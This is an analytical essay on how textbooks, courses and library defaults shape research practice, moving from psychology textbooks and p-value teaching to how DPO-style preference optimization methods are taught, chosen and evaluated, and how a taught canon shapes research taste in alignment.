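Introductory psychology textbooks offer a more direct test of whether criticism reaches students, because many widely taught studies have since been challenged. In the standard account of the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, students who played guards turned cruel of their own accord. Critics have questioned almost every part of that account. Richard Griggs examined 13 introductory textbooks and, as PsyPost reports, found the experiment in 11. Five of those 11 included no criticism, and the other six included very little.

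Griggs suggested that textbook authors might leave out the criticism because they lack space, don't know about it, or find the experimenter's replies convincing. The Psychologist reports that textbooks had come to spend more pages on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks, but still left out much of the criticism. Lack of space does not explain that omission. The Psychologist mentions another possible reason, that authors think caveats would spoil a compelling story.

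Broader audits have found errors in most books, though their results depend on what the auditors count. Utah Valley University's *New UVU Research Examines Inaccuracies in Psychology Textbooks* reports that 23 of 29 textbooks had at least one factual inaccuracy about intelligence. Because one mistake in a whole section was enough for a book to be counted, the figure is weak evidence of how badly a typical book would mislead a student. Ferguson, Brown and Torres (2018), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, checked how 24 leading textbooks treated disputed topics and popular legends, and found that the books often failed to tell students that researchers disagreed.

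Brown and Ferguson later examined whether newer textbooks were better, as Dolan (2026) describes in *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates*. They asked 393 psychology professors which topics textbooks covered badly, and 34 replied. They chose 11 topics from the answers, including the prison experiment, video game violence and the murder of Kitty Genovese, which 38 witnesses supposedly watched without helping. Two raters then scored 16 textbooks available in 2018 and 18 newer ones in 2023.

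The newer books were more accurate about Genovese and video games, but more one-sided about the physical punishment of children and the brain's ability to change with experience. The most common change was to drop a troublesome topic altogether. Brown and Ferguson see this as a missed opportunity, and for the best-known stories it probably is. Students who never read about Genovese in a textbook are likely to hear the legend elsewhere, without the correction. Leaving out an obscure finding that failed does much less harm.

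The two raters who decided what counted as bias weren't neutral about all the topics. Brown told Dolan that he and Ferguson had personally seen video game violence covered poorly. The professors' survey was a sensible precaution, but the 34 people who chose to answer may not represent the profession. The audit is more reliable on the legends, where textbooks can be checked against records, than on the live debates. It shows fairly clearly that some books had corrected the legends within five years and others still had not.

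### Two theories of testing in one recipe

Psychologists also learn from textbooks how to decide whether a result is real. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues in *Mindless Statistics* (2004) that they learn a ritual. The researcher assumes that two groups do not differ, then calculates the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if that assumption is true. If the p-value is below 5%, the researcher rejects the assumption and accepts the theory that prompted the study. No statistician proposed this procedure. In Gigerenzer's account, textbook authors assembled it from the work of people who disagreed bitterly.

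Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence against a single hypothesis. In his later writings he wanted researchers to report the exact value and use their judgment, and he thought the test suited problems they knew little about. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for deciding between two definite hypotheses. Under their approach, researchers decide before the experiment how often they will tolerate each kind of mistake, and those choices determine the sample size. The result determines which hypothesis they act on, but it doesn't measure how strongly the data support that hypothesis.

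Suppose a treatment raises scores by half a standard deviation. A researcher following Neyman and Pearson, who wants an 80% chance of detecting that effect with a 5% threshold, calculates that the study needs about 64 people in each group. A researcher following the ritual never states an effect size and may use 20 in each group because others do. That study has about a one in three chance of detecting the effect. If it misses the effect, the researcher is likely to conclude that the treatment doesn't work. Fisher's theory doesn't justify that conclusion, and Neyman and Pearson's justifies it only if the researcher planned a sample large enough to detect a stated effect.

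Gigerenzer traces the mixture to psychology textbooks of the 1940s and 1950s, which taught statistics as a single body of knowledge and usually didn't name the statisticians behind it or mention their disagreement. He recalls asking the writer of a successful textbook why a later edition had dropped its chapter on a third approach, Bayesian statistics. The writer partly blamed fellow researchers who mainly wanted to get their papers published. A single procedure suits such readers and is also easy to teach and mark.

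He also cites a survey by Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss (2002), who showed six false statements about a significant result to 113 people at German psychology departments. All of the students accepted at least one, as did 90% of the lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics and 80% of those who taught it. Teachers shared their students' mistakes, but the survey can't establish that the textbooks caused them, because p-values are hard to understand however anyone explains them.

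The statistician Erich Lehmann, who had studied under Neyman, argued in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses: One Theory or Two?* (1993) that the two theories differ in philosophy but complement each other in most practical respects. A researcher can plan the sample size as Neyman and Pearson advised and then report the exact p-value as Fisher did. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to combining the theories at all, but it does not justify the ritual, which omits the planning that Neyman and Pearson required and the judgment that Fisher required. Even researchers who work to correct other people's mistakes follow the ritual, as when they counted the mammography trial as a reversal because its p-value was 0.11.

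### What carries over to alignment

Preference optimization already has a small example of merging. Li ran SimPO with a β of 0.1, which suits DPO but not SimPO. A course that taught "β, usually 0.1" as a general fact about preference training would repeat the mistake of the textbooks Gigerenzer criticises, because it would present the number without the theory that gave it meaning.

Several reasoning methods looked powerful because researchers had copied a baseline or trained it with faulty software, much as the lung operation looked powerful because surgeons had assumed a baseline without measuring it. Alignment researchers have much less excuse than surgeons for leaving a popular method untested, because large claims are inexpensive to check. If scores vary between runs as much as Li found for DPO, three runs of each method would detect a true ten-point gain more than nine times in ten.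 PulMiCC took six years to recruit 93 patients, while Li's whole study cost less than $1,000. Tests of language models also don't require patients to accept the older treatment and risk dying if the new one is better.

Alignment results are harder to pool than medical ones. Researchers could combine trials of streptokinase from 1959 to 1988 because patients' hearts had not changed much in between. Language models change within months, and Li's rankings changed with the size of the model. A cumulative meta-analysis of DPO and SimPO might give a precise answer about models that nobody trains any more. The compression stockings are a closer parallel, because each new generation of models is like a new group of patients. A result from one generation is a reason to expect a similar result in the next, but it needs to be tested again before anyone teaches it as a recommendation.

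Institutions like medicine's would help alignment research less than one might expect. NICE repeated the "close to zero" figure with a reference that did not support it, and a guideline body for alignment could do the same with a claim from a method paper. No committee could give interpretability research the agreement medicine has about what to measure. Everyone agrees that a trial of a heart drug should count deaths, while researchers who study sparse autoencoders still disagree about what their tools are for.

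Doctors who learned about streptokinase 13 years late could still use it for the rest of their careers, but a lecturer who waited even two or three years for evidence before teaching an alignment method might be describing something developers had already replaced. Slow publishing is a poor excuse for outdated material in this field, though, since organisers can rewrite an online syllabus between terms.

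## What practitioners choose, and how far teaching explains it

A misleading lesson about alignment methods does practical harm only if people later choose methods because of it. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do, or surveyed practitioners about how they pick a preference method.

A fairly simple experiment could randomly give half the students in a course a lesson that presents DPO's variants as a series of repairs, and the other half the same formulas with a table of comparisons. Some weeks later, every student would get the same preference data and computing budget, and the organisers would record which methods they tried and kept. The study would need about 170 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% of the students who saw the table chose plain DPO and 45% of the others did.

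Observing what practitioners use is much less informative, because causes other than teaching lead to the same choices. A software library uses its default training settings unless the user changes them. Engineers also copy published recipes, imitate leading laboratories, and choose what their data and budget allow. Courses usually teach the same methods with the same libraries, so someone who runs DPO with a β of 0.1 could be doing so because of a course or any of these other causes.

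The timing rules out courses as the main cause of DPO's first success. Lambert dates the first popular model trained with it, Zephyr-β, to October 2023, five months after the DPO paper and well before Lambert's Stanford lecture on the subject. A similar method, SLiC-HF, had come out earlier but never caught on, and Lambert admits it is hard to say why. Lambert thinks DPO's main contribution was making experiments cheaper and easier. Courses could still have influenced the many people who entered the field later.

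### One engineer's choice

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 pairs of answers to customers' questions, with the preferred answer in each pair marked. She also has a small model that already follows instructions, one graphics processor and a few hundred dollars. Her data narrow her choice of method before she reads anything. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above average, so it needs a way to score new answers. She could train a reward model on her pairs to do this, but DPO and its variants can use the pairs directly.

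She might start with a course. Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used training library TRL, offers a lesson called *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. It opens by claiming that DPO "revolutionizes preference alignment" and soon gives her code to copy. DeepLearning.AI's lesson, *Basics of DPO*, is more restrained. The instructor recommends DPO mainly for small changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model a new name, and warns that a model can learn shortcuts, for example by relying on special words that occur only in the preferred answers.

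Next she would probably open the library's documentation. The quick start in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* names a model and a dataset and sets no options, so anyone who copies it gets the defaults. The trainer supports fifteen losses, with plain DPO as the default. Hugging Face describes most of the others neutrally, as proposals, and mentions better results for only one. But the page also reprints the DPO paper's abstract, including the inventors' claim that the method doesn't need much tuning.

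The third column of the table comes from Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a long guide to how the company trained its small model, SmolLM3.

| | Course lesson | TRL default | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | DPO | DPO | APO-zero, a DPO variant |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 did best |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 | 1 in early tests |
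| Said to keep the model closer to its starting point | Lower β | Higher β | Lower β |

The lesson and the library use the same method and the same β, so engineers who followed either one could report that they had "used DPO", but their training runs would be very different. With the lesson's code, her 10,000 pairs produce 625 updates. With the library's defaults on one processor, they produce 3,750 updates at twice the learning rate. Both use an optimizer that makes the size of each update roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the second run could move the model up to twelve times as far.

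A newcomer who browsed only Hugging Face's example scripts could easily conclude that DPO was out of date. In September 2026, Hugging Face's *Examples* listed 45 scripts, of which 19 used GRPO, ten used SFT and only one used plain DPO, on a model that handles images as well as text. These counts don't measure popularity, because Hugging Face keeps basic training scripts elsewhere and users can run DPO with a single command. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* lists DPO as one of the library's three main techniques, alongside SFT and GRPO, and *Training customization* uses the DPO trainer for its examples.

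TRL also divides its methods into stable and experimental ones. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a method becomes stable when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. The rule doesn't depend on whether the method trains better models. DPO is stable and ORPO is experimental. PPO, the standard algorithm of textbook RLHF, is also experimental, according to Hugging Face's *TRL*. Cautious engineers will prefer a stable method, which increases its use and helps keep it stable. KTO was still experimental in June 2026 but had lost that label by August, according to a later version of Hugging Face's *TRL*. If its use rose after that, the rise would be hard to interpret, because rising use is also a reason for making a method stable.

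Switching libraries would hardly widen her choice. Of the nine that Hugging Face compared in March 2026, five offered ready-made preference training. All five included DPO, and two offered no other method. TRL had about 3 million downloads a month, several times as many as any other library in the comparison. Automated systems download software repeatedly, so the number of users must be much smaller. Ludwig, which was not in the comparison, also sets β to 0.1 by default.

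The lesson, TRL, the playbook and SmolLM3 all come from Hugging Face, and TRL's page on DPO links to the course, so it makes little sense to ask whether this engineer followed her course or her library. The lesson and the library do use slightly different settings, which could help a researcher. Training a public model with one pass and the lower learning rate suggests that its developer copied the lesson, while three passes and the higher rate suggest the library's defaults. Some developers publish their settings, so a researcher could count how many match each source, allowing for defaults that changed between versions.

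### A setting explained backwards

The last row of the table shows a more serious disagreement. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model, as the RLHF objective shows. Hugging Face's TRL documentation and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to a rival platform, both state this correctly, but the course lesson reverses the relationship.

Hugging Face also advises students in that lesson to lower β if the model overfits its preference data and to raise it if the model has hardly changed. For a run that trains to completion, both pieces of advice are backwards, so a student who follows them could make overfitting worse. In a short run the effect is less predictable because β also scales each update, though the usual optimizer largely cancels that scaling.

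The same mistake appears in the playbook's explanation of its own experiment. Hugging Face tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.99 on SmolLM3. The best was 0.1, and lower values left the model worse than it had been before preference training. The team concluded that matching the preference data was more useful than staying close to the reference model. But a lower β lets the model move further from the reference, so the result suggests the opposite. Engineers can copy the value of 0.1 without harm, but if they rely on the explanation, they will adjust β in the wrong direction on their next project.

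Wolfe made the same slip in a popular newsletter and agreed when a reader pointed it out. This slip would be a good test of whether teaching causes worse choices, because the correct direction follows from the mathematics, whichever method proves best. An experimenter could give students an overfitted model and record which way they move β.

### What released models used

Developers of openly documented models describe their choices in more detail, and sometimes give reasons. The table shows the main stages after pretraining.

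| Model | Main stages, in order |
|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (July 2025) | Extra training on reasoning, SFT, anchored preference optimization (APO), merging of saved versions |
| Olmo 3 (late 2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Length-normalised DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | SFT, reinforcement learning in many environments, RLHF |

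Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a math problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), puts preference tuning between SFT and reinforcement learning for both its instruction-following and reasoning models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) confirms that order. The entry for Liquid AI's LFM2 relies on Lambert's RLHF Book lecture.

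That lecture also lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the models that used a form of DPO, combined with another loss in a single stage. NVIDIA's summary in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) doesn't mention such a stage. Lambert may mean another model in the family, or a smaller step the summary leaves out. Nemotron 3 Nano did learn from preferences through RLHF, but on this evidence it is a doubtful example of DPO. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) says NVIDIA used GRPO to train on many kinds of task at once, whereas earlier models had needed separate stages.

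NVIDIA kept moving in that direction in 2026. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, it trained Nemotron 3 Super in 21 set-ups covering mathematics, code, tool use and dialogue, where the model produced 1.2 million attempts. In November, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reported further gains from reinforcement learning on tasks that experts had built. The share of office-automation tasks the model completed rose from 10% to 33% in human resources and from 20% to 25% in customer support, though the customer-support gain could be chance. Pairs of finished answers are a poor fit for this kind of work because the model has to act and see what happens.

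Lambert attributes the wider move away from DPO mostly to resources. According to the RLHF Book lecture, DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and most laboratories have enough engineers to do something harder that works better. Resources also explain some decisions to stay with DPO. Hugging Face skipped reinforcement learning for SmolLM3 mostly because it lacked time, but also because the model already compared well with others of its size.

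The SmolLM3 team chose its variant, APO, by experiment. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* says that APO had proved more stable than DPO elsewhere and scored higher in the team's own tests. The library still influenced the choice, because the team compared losses that it could switch with one line of TRL code. The playbook reports that APO-zero improved instruction following by 15 to 20 points over the model before any preference training. Its text gives no figure for the lead over plain DPO, although it says readers may find "significant gains" by trying other losses.

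Ai2's choice of data for Olmo 3 came from research by people who then worked on the model. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment with a model that scored 76.0% on school mathematics. Training it to imitate answers from a slightly weaker model lowered its score to 70.3%, and training it to imitate a much weaker one lowered it to 46.4%. Using DPO to train it to prefer the slightly weaker model's answers to the much weaker model's raised its score to 81.5%. The Olmo 3 team used this idea to build pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. SmolLM3's developers used a similar design, training their model to prefer answers from a 32-billion-parameter model to those from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

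Smaller teams say they copy such recipes. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes applying the stages of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 on a single machine, "inspired by these recipes". Smaller teams can copy the order of the stages more easily than the scale. Ai2 used about 4.9 million processor hours just to generate training data for Olmo 3, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*.

A training recipe is hard to copy exactly even with the original code. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes an outside group that reused Ai2's scripts for an earlier model, OLMo 2. The SFT script averaged the loss by default, but Ai2's logged run had summed it. A team that ran the script without checking would have averaged the loss while believing it was reproducing Ai2's run. For the reinforcement learning stages, the learning rates in Ai2's experiment names differed from those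 in its commands. The group had to choose between them and reported its choice.

None of these developers mentions a course. This is only weak evidence that teaching didn't influence their choices, because engineers rarely credit the lesson where they first heard of a method. They do mention experiments, lack of time and published recipes, all of which seem to have mattered.

### Two student projects

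Student projects show what people do shortly after learning a method. In Stanford's CS224R course in 2025, students who took the default project trained a model with half a billion parameters using SFT and DPO, then tried an extension of their own choice. A leaderboard showed the share of prompts on which each model beat a reference model.

One group trained DPO models with values of β from 0.01 to 0.2, several learning rates and up to 61,000 preference pairs. The best won 9.75% of the time, just short of the 10% threshold. The group then tried IPO and a variant called XPO, partly because each needed only a small change to their DPO code and partly because they liked the theory. Both scored about 3%. Training data written by a stronger model didn't help either.

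A second group of students compared five methods on the same starting model and recommended ORPO for real use. ORPO won 19.0% of the time and DPO 15.75%. The comparison was not controlled, because the students took the strength settings from the original papers and gave ORPO a learning rate almost three times as high as DPO's. The limit on answer length also mattered more than the method. When the limit was raised from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the same DPO model's win rate fell to 6.5% and ORPO's fell to 6.75%.

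Both groups seem to have used the same leaderboard, and their plain DPO models differed by six points, about twice ORPO's lead. The first group searched thoroughly but never tried a learning rate above 0.000001, while the second used 0.000003. The first group may have missed the best setting, and its lower rates may be why its training loss hardly moved from its starting value, though the groups also differed in other ways.

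The course had assigned DPO, so its appearance in these reports isn't evidence that students preferred it. Students did choose their own extensions, and the first group justified its choice by convenience and theory, not evidence from comparisons. This fits the worry that students learn to value a fix for the reasoning behind it, but a few project reports can't show a trend, and students with a deadline have good reason to prefer a one-line change.

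### When a default is good enough

If the engineer with 10,000 pairs chooses a poor loss, her model will be worse than it would have been with a better one. But searching for a better loss takes time and money, and the search can easily mislead her.

Suppose she compares five methods whose true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that scores also vary between runs by 2.3 points, as they did for DPO in Li's study. If she runs each method once and keeps the winner, it will seem to beat the average method by 2.9 points, but its expected real advantage is only about half a point. Running each method five times would raise that advantage to 0.8 points. At about $3 a run, the average in Li's study, one run of each method costs $15 and five runs of each cost $75, plus her time. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, one run of each would give an expected real advantage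 of about 2.8 points.

The published comparisons don't show which case she is in, but they give her no strong reason to expect large differences on customer service. She should probably start with plain DPO and spend her first runs on the learning rate. Hugging Face found in its tests on SmolLM3 that results stayed fairly stable between 2,000 and 340,000 preference pairs, while too high a learning rate clearly harmed the model's reasoning. The playbook recommends rates 5 to 20 times lower than the SFT rate.

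She should also test the whole sequence of stages, not just the last one. Geng and Lambert report that one SFT model was worse than another before DPO but much better after both went through it, so a team that kept only the best model at each stage would have discarded the one that ended up better.

Following a taught default is reasonable when a mistake would be easy to notice and undo, and when the task resembles the ones the default was developed for. It is riskier when the data look different. By default, TRL cuts off each prompt and its answer after a combined 1,024 tokens, which is probably enough for most replies to customers. But SmolLM3's answers to competition problems had a median length of about 16,000 tokens in its reasoning mode. An engineer who used the default on answers that long would train the model only on their opening paragraphs, without the endings that show which answer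 was right.

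## How a taught canon shapes research taste

Research taste is the judgment that guides a researcher's choice of problem before anyone knows the results. A researcher who picks a poor problem may not find out for a year, and may have planned the next project around it by then. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes taste in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Nanda's *My Research Process* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd results to pursue and which experiments will be convincing.

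### Where taste comes from

Olah and Nanda both think that people can learn research taste, and that slow feedback makes this hard. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a fix worked, but testing a research idea often takes months. Newcomers therefore rely on other people's experience. Olah suggests that students list their ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ratings they disagree with. Nanda advises them to predict a mentor's answer before hearing it. Students can also learn from published papers, but Nanda calls these "a biased dataset" because failed projects seldom get published. He also warns that new researchers often assume everything in a paper was done for a good reason. Many newcomers get their first examples from a course, and these serve as exemplars in Kuhn's sense.

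A mentor's ratings measure how well a student's taste matches the mentor's, which is useful only if the mentor's taste is good. Olah warns that collaborators and advisers strongly influence a researcher's taste, and recommends working out the best case for a rival school. Some researchers who replied to him went further. Christian Szegedy recalled that most of his mistakes came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work was on ideas everybody initially called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since nobody asks for advice from people who ignored their mentors and failed.

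### When the model project is another fix

A student who works through a list of DPO's successors sees the same kind of project several times. Someone finds a fault in a method, changes the formula and reports a higher score. The student could reasonably conclude that good research looks like this. The pattern is useful to know because looking for faults is a large part of research, and a small change to a known method gives a beginner working code and an obvious baseline.

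But the list leaves out the attempts that failed. Suppose 100 groups each try to fix DPO. Ten find a real improvement, ten more get a high score by luck, and only these twenty publish. A student who reads all twenty papers sees twenty successes, though only ten of the 100 attempts worked. The list also leaves out other kinds of project, such as building better data or comparing existing methods. A student who has learned only from fixes might not recognise Li's test of nineteen variants as a contribution.

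Researchers had noticed a preference for small fixes before DPO existed. Arthur Allshire, who also replied to Olah, observed that many reinforcement learning researchers focused on small changes to algorithms, although the biggest gains had come from better simulation. His observation doesn't show that they learned this habit from courses. Small changes take little effort and are easy to publish, and the Stanford students who tried IPO and XPO chose those methods partly because they needed so little new code. Nobody seems to have tested whether students who learn a field as a series of fixes go on to propose more fixes than other students.

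### What happens to famous papers as a field grows

There is better evidence on what happens once a field has a canon. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They compared citation patterns in years when a field produced few papers with those in years when it produced many. The table gives their estimates for a small and a very large field.

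| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | Less than a year |
| Papers with a positive "disruption" score | 49% | 13% |

In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Over the same growth, the share of citations going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

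Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors present their work that way. New ideas also arrive so fast that they compete for attention and none can spread gradually. DPO entered courses quickly, which resembles the fast route to fame in the table, and artificial intelligence was among the ten largest subjects Chu and Evans charted. However, DPO is only one paper, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

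They also mention, but did not measure, that established scholars pass on their view of a field through reading lists and syllabuses. One of their results suggests that training isn't the main reason researchers cite the canon. How often a paper cited the canon depended much more on the field's size when the researcher wrote the paper than on its size when the researcher entered the field. Veterans who had trained in small fields also cited famous papers more as their fields grew.

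Some of the rise in the correlation may be statistical. A paper that can expect 10 citations a year will often get 7 or 13, which is enough to reorder a list. A paper that can expect 1,000 will usually get between 970 and 1,030. Rankings would therefore look steadier in a large field even if readers' interests changed as quickly as in a small one. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered beyond the passage of time, but acknowledge that they could not rule out other causes.

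Chu and Evans's study is good evidence that attention becomes concentrated in large fields, but much weaker evidence that researchers there have fewer new ideas, because citations don't measure ideas directly. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet, as they point out, the field has hardly stagnated. That paper describes a way to measure protein, and biologists cite it because they used the method. The disruption score has a similar weakness. It is high when later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. If everyone in a large field cites the same famous papers out of habit, scores will fall even if new papers are as original as before.

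### Agreeing quickly and agreeing correctly

A shared canon also helps researchers build on one another's results, because those who accept the same methods don't have to reopen every dispute. Philosophers of science have used simple models to study when such agreement comes too early.

Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example of four medical researchers who each work on whichever of two treatments seems better, a new one or an old one they already understand well. They learn nothing about the new treatment by working on the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but each test of it has a 40% chance of making it look worse. Only two of the researchers, C and D, think it is probably better, so only they test it, and both get misleading results.

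| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | Belief after seeing both results | Belief after seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

Each bad result multiplies the odds on the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the researchers share their results, everyone's belief in the new treatment falls below 50%, so nobody tests it again or discovers the mistake. If they keep their results to themselves, D keeps testing it and may still find the truth.

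The chance of two bad results in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the four keep testing and updating in the same way, the chance that they all eventually abandon the better treatment is 44% with full sharing and 30% with none. But without sharing, A and B never try the new treatment, however well it does for the others. Zollman's simulations of larger groups showed a similar trade-off. Groups whose members heard from only two neighbours settled on the better option more often than groups whose members heard from everyone, but they took much longer.

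A popular syllabus is a little like full sharing, because thousands of newcomers learn about the same few early results. If those results are misleading, few people may still want to test the alternative. This is the best argument from the models for teaching rival methods, even ones that currently look slightly worse.

The argument depends on the problem being hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had set the two options' success rates at 50% and 50.1%. The benefit of talking less disappeared when the gap was larger, when researchers collected more data at a time, or when there were more researchers. Similarly, in the four-person example, if each test points to the better treatment 80% of the time instead of 60%, the chance of losing that treatment is about 6% with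 or without sharing.

Preference optimization partly fits the hard case, since differences between losses are often small and researchers often train each method only once. But many groups work on it, which makes it less like that case. Even for hard problems, keeping researchers ignorant of one another's work would be a poor remedy, because it would also delay good results. Running more seeds makes each result more reliable without that delay.

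In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a later survey of the field, Zollman (2025) agrees that diversity brings little benefit on easy problems. On hard problems, several laboratory experiments have found that limiting information sometimes helps a group by keeping its members' behaviour varied, though many of the models' predictions remain untested. He also points out that exploration is a public good. Someone who tests an unpopular option bears the loss if it fails, while everyone benefits if it works, so groups tend to explore too little. A student who needs a publication has an especially strong reason to leave exploration to others.

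### Students who inherit a view

In Zollman's model, researchers change their minds whenever the evidence changes. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, assume instead that students adopt their adviser's paradigm and keep it for life. In their model, one paradigm is better and tends to produce better work. A randomly chosen senior scientist decides whether each candidate gets a permanent job, and slightly favours candidates who share the scientist's paradigm.

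Suppose unbiased senior scientists would hire 50% of the candidates from the better school and 45% of those from the worse one. With a 10% bias, senior scientists from the better school reject its candidates 10% less often and accept the other school's candidates 10% less often, while those from the worse school do both 10% more often. If only a tenth of senior scientists belong to the better school, its candidates succeed 46.0% of the time and their rivals 48.6%, so the better school shrinks until it disappears. By Akerlof and Michaillat's formula, it needs about 24% of the senior posts to survive. If unbiased senior scientists would instead hire 60% from the better school and 40% from the worse one, the better school would eventually win despite the same bias, however small it was at first.

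The danger therefore comes from weak evidence combined with a small bias. Alignment research has plenty of weak evidence, and its training programmes give mentors a similar power to choose. But the assumption of lifelong loyalty looks too strong for this field. Nanda's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after its own tests, and his students could learn from that change of mind as well as from the earlier enthusiasm.

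### Are newcomers drawn to easy problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares most of his field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his motivation and funding, so over time the field fills up with people like him.

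To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and that each year 40% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After two years, 32 of the remaining 40 work on tractable problems, even though nobody taught them to prefer these. Wentworth also thinks newcomers flinch away from hard problems when they see no way to start. He blames recruitment through university clubs more than teaching, and wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc.

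Wentworth assumes that most of this work misses the important problems, and links to other posts for the argument. He also grants that, in his model of selection, the easy problems could be the right ones. A later reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", and that Wentworth was mostly complaining that other people's taste differed from his. Another reviewer found the post insightful but thought researchers could do great work by following well-developed curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

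A different defence of Bob comes from Nanda's advice to beginners. They need feedback, so he recommends starting with projects that give clear results fairly quickly. Someone who has finished several small projects has learned to design experiments and interpret results, and may have learned much more than someone who has spent a year stuck.

This defence works better for some parts of taste than others. Nanda expects people to improve quickly at designing experiments and much more slowly at choosing problems, because feedback on that choice can take years. A student could therefore become very good at testing DPO variants without learning whether the field needs another one. Quick feedback also has to be accurate, and a student who compares methods with one training run each may learn to trust a bad idea. A small, careful comparison of existing methods would be just as tractable and would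 teach better habits.

Olah gave a more even-handed account of the choice in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He said researchers can work on popular problems, where they may produce an important result a week or a month sooner, or try to "beat the market" by finding problems that others undervalue. He considered both worthwhile. He had taken the second approach with interpretability, which he described as a big bet that most people weren't making. In July 2025, Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research.

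### What programme graduates work on

Figures from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with research mentors, are consistent with that change. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of participants' presentations featured interpretability research. At the end of the programme, more than 60% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, which gave them a reason to prefer projects that would produce a paper.

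But the 52% is very weak evidence of what courses had taught the participants. MATS had 63 participants and 20 mentors that winter, so the topics depended heavily on which mentors took part and whom they accepted, and funding affects both. Interpretability was also attracting attention outside courses, and people who already liked it may have been more likely to apply.

Later surveys of former participants don't resolve this. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. These figures describe their jobs more than their topics. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked former participants how the programme had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The people who chose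 to answer were probably more successful than average, and the published analysis says not to treat their answers as a controlled estimate of the programme's effect.

None of these data separate the effect of teaching from the effects of funding and mentors. Application forms might come closer, because applicants state their interests before any mentor chooses them. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme. If the forms also recorded which course each applicant had taken, and in what year, researchers could check whether interest in a topic changed after a course changed its readings. They would still have to allow for news about the topic, which reaches applicants and course designers at the same time.

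## Ways to teach methods whose evidence is unsettled

A lecturer planning next term's course can't wait for researchers to agree about SimPO or sparse autoencoders. Students will see these methods in papers and code as soon as they start work, and they need to understand what they do. A course limited to techniques with settled evidence would teach very little. Waiting can also make a lesson useless, because developers may have replaced a method by the time anyone has tested it thoroughly.

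Early teaching can also expose mistakes. When Wolfe explained β backwards in a newsletter, a reader could point out the error because the explanation was specific enough to check, unlike a vague remark that β "balances" two goals. But correction needs a reader who knows better and a writer who responds, and Hugging Face's course lesson also explains β backwards.

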